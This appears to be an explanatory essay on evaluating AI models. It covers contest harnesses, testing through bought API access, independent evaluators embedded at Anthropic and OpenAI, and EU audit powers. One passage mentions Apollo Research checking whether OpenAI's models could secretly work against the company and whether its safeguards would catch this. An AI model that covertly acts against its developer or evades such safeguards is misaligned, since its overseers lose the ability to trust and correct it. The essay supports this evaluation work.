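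Organisers and developers can prevent some disputes like the one between OpenAI and ARC Prize by agreeing on the harness beforehand. Organisers can also run the systems themselves, as Abouzaid and colleagues did in First Proof's second round, though this can leave out the strongest unreleased systems.

Developers will want a say in such rules, and the IOAI lets each company in its AI track propose one representative for the jury, subject to approval. Representatives can raise questions and propose decisions, but the olympiad's scientific committee and board make the binding decisions. That seems a reasonable compromise, and it resembles the mathematics olympiad, where team leaders argue for their pupils' marks but do not set them alone.

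### Testing public models without asking

An organiser can test a model without the developer taking part by buying access like any other customer. MathArena and Deedy Das tested models on olympiad problems without needing the developers' permission. The tester waits until the problems are public, sends them to each model through an API or a chat window, and has people or other models grade the answers. The developer does not control when the result comes out.

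Outsiders can test a released model, and a bad result hurts its developer whether or not it enters a contest, so fear of losing in public is no longer much of a reason to stay out. But these tests also make official entry less valuable, because an organiser's confirmation adds little once several outsiders have reported that a model solves every problem. Independent testing may therefore leave the public well informed about products on sale while giving their developers even less reason to enter.

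The main practical limit of buying access to models is that outsiders can buy only what a company sells. In 2025 this excluded the models that OpenAI and Google ran on the mathematics olympiad. Organisers who want to test the best systems, including those not on sale, still need the developers' cooperation.

The seller also sets the terms, and can limit the number of requests, refuse some kinds of task or close an account. Arne Elofsson ran into such limits when he entered the AlphaFold 3 server in CASP. The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where safeguards may stop a released model from attacking a test system and only the developer can switch them off.

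The cost of testing a model depends mostly on the length of the task. Cline's best runs on the olympiad problems cost a few dollars each, while ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost tens of thousands. A university group could easily afford olympiad tests every year but would struggle to pay for testing every new model on long tasks.

Finally, testing a model through an API can reveal the problems to its developer. This matters little for an olympiad, because the problems are already public by then and organisers write new ones every year. But a benchmark that reuses the same problems for years needs the company to agree not to store them, which limits how far the organiser can test a model without the company's consent.

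### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on September 12. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

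Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, drew doubts about independence. Anthropic agreed to pay for the work, although the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against this sort of commercial tie in an open letter.

The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities and risks, is considerably stronger. Six METR staff get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, but cannot see user data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can ask it to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may tell the public that it has removed something. Elbadil's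 *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without permission, but those in the lowest need Anthropic's approval.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

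In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that these terms are valuable but fall short of what Altman promised, because OpenAI decides what to share for each assessment and does not give general employee-level access. It is also unclear how freely staff will talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

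These arrangements depend on the companies' continued goodwill. The companies can choose the evaluators, limit the scope and let an agreement expire. The evaluators are small organisations, and CNBC notes that nobody has settled how to fund them. An evaluator paid by the developers may lose its main customer if it is too critical, but without that income somebody else has to find the money every year.

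### Legal duties, and what an audit leaves out

A law can turn such a promise into a duty. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if it lacks the information to judge whether the developer is obeying the rules, or if it wants to investigate a large-scale risk. The office can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and a developer can't refuse simply because it thinks the test would be bad publicity.

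The power would avoid two limits of testing as a customer, since the Office doesn't depend on ordinary terms of use and can ask for more than the public interface. But the power is meant for enforcing the Act and investigating risks. It doesn't require a company to enter an olympiad or the Office to rank companies by how well their models prove theorems.

A contest compares several systems under the same conditions, while an auditor examines one company to find out whether its models are dangerous, whether its safeguards work or whether it follows its own rules. The most useful evidence for an audit may be internal messages, training records and accounts of accidents, which no contest would reveal. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it will not produce a comparison of their systems unless both companies agree to similar tests and let it publish the results side by side.

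Audits also have to leave out more than contests do. The public can check a proof from First Proof line by line, but it cannot check an auditor's conclusion if the evidence is confidential. Even a good audit does not show what a model will do elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from such results beyond the specific settings of the test. Contests have the same weakness, but readers can at least see the task.

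Embedded evaluators could nevertheless help check the conditions of a run, a problem that contest organisers have not solved. With access to the company's records, they could check how much computing power the model used and whether a person had helped it, count the failed attempts and confirm that the company had registered the run in advance. The published agreements concern safety, and neither company has announced plans to use evaluators this way. If a company did use them this way, its self-tests would be much more believable, and it would have less reason to enter the contest itself.
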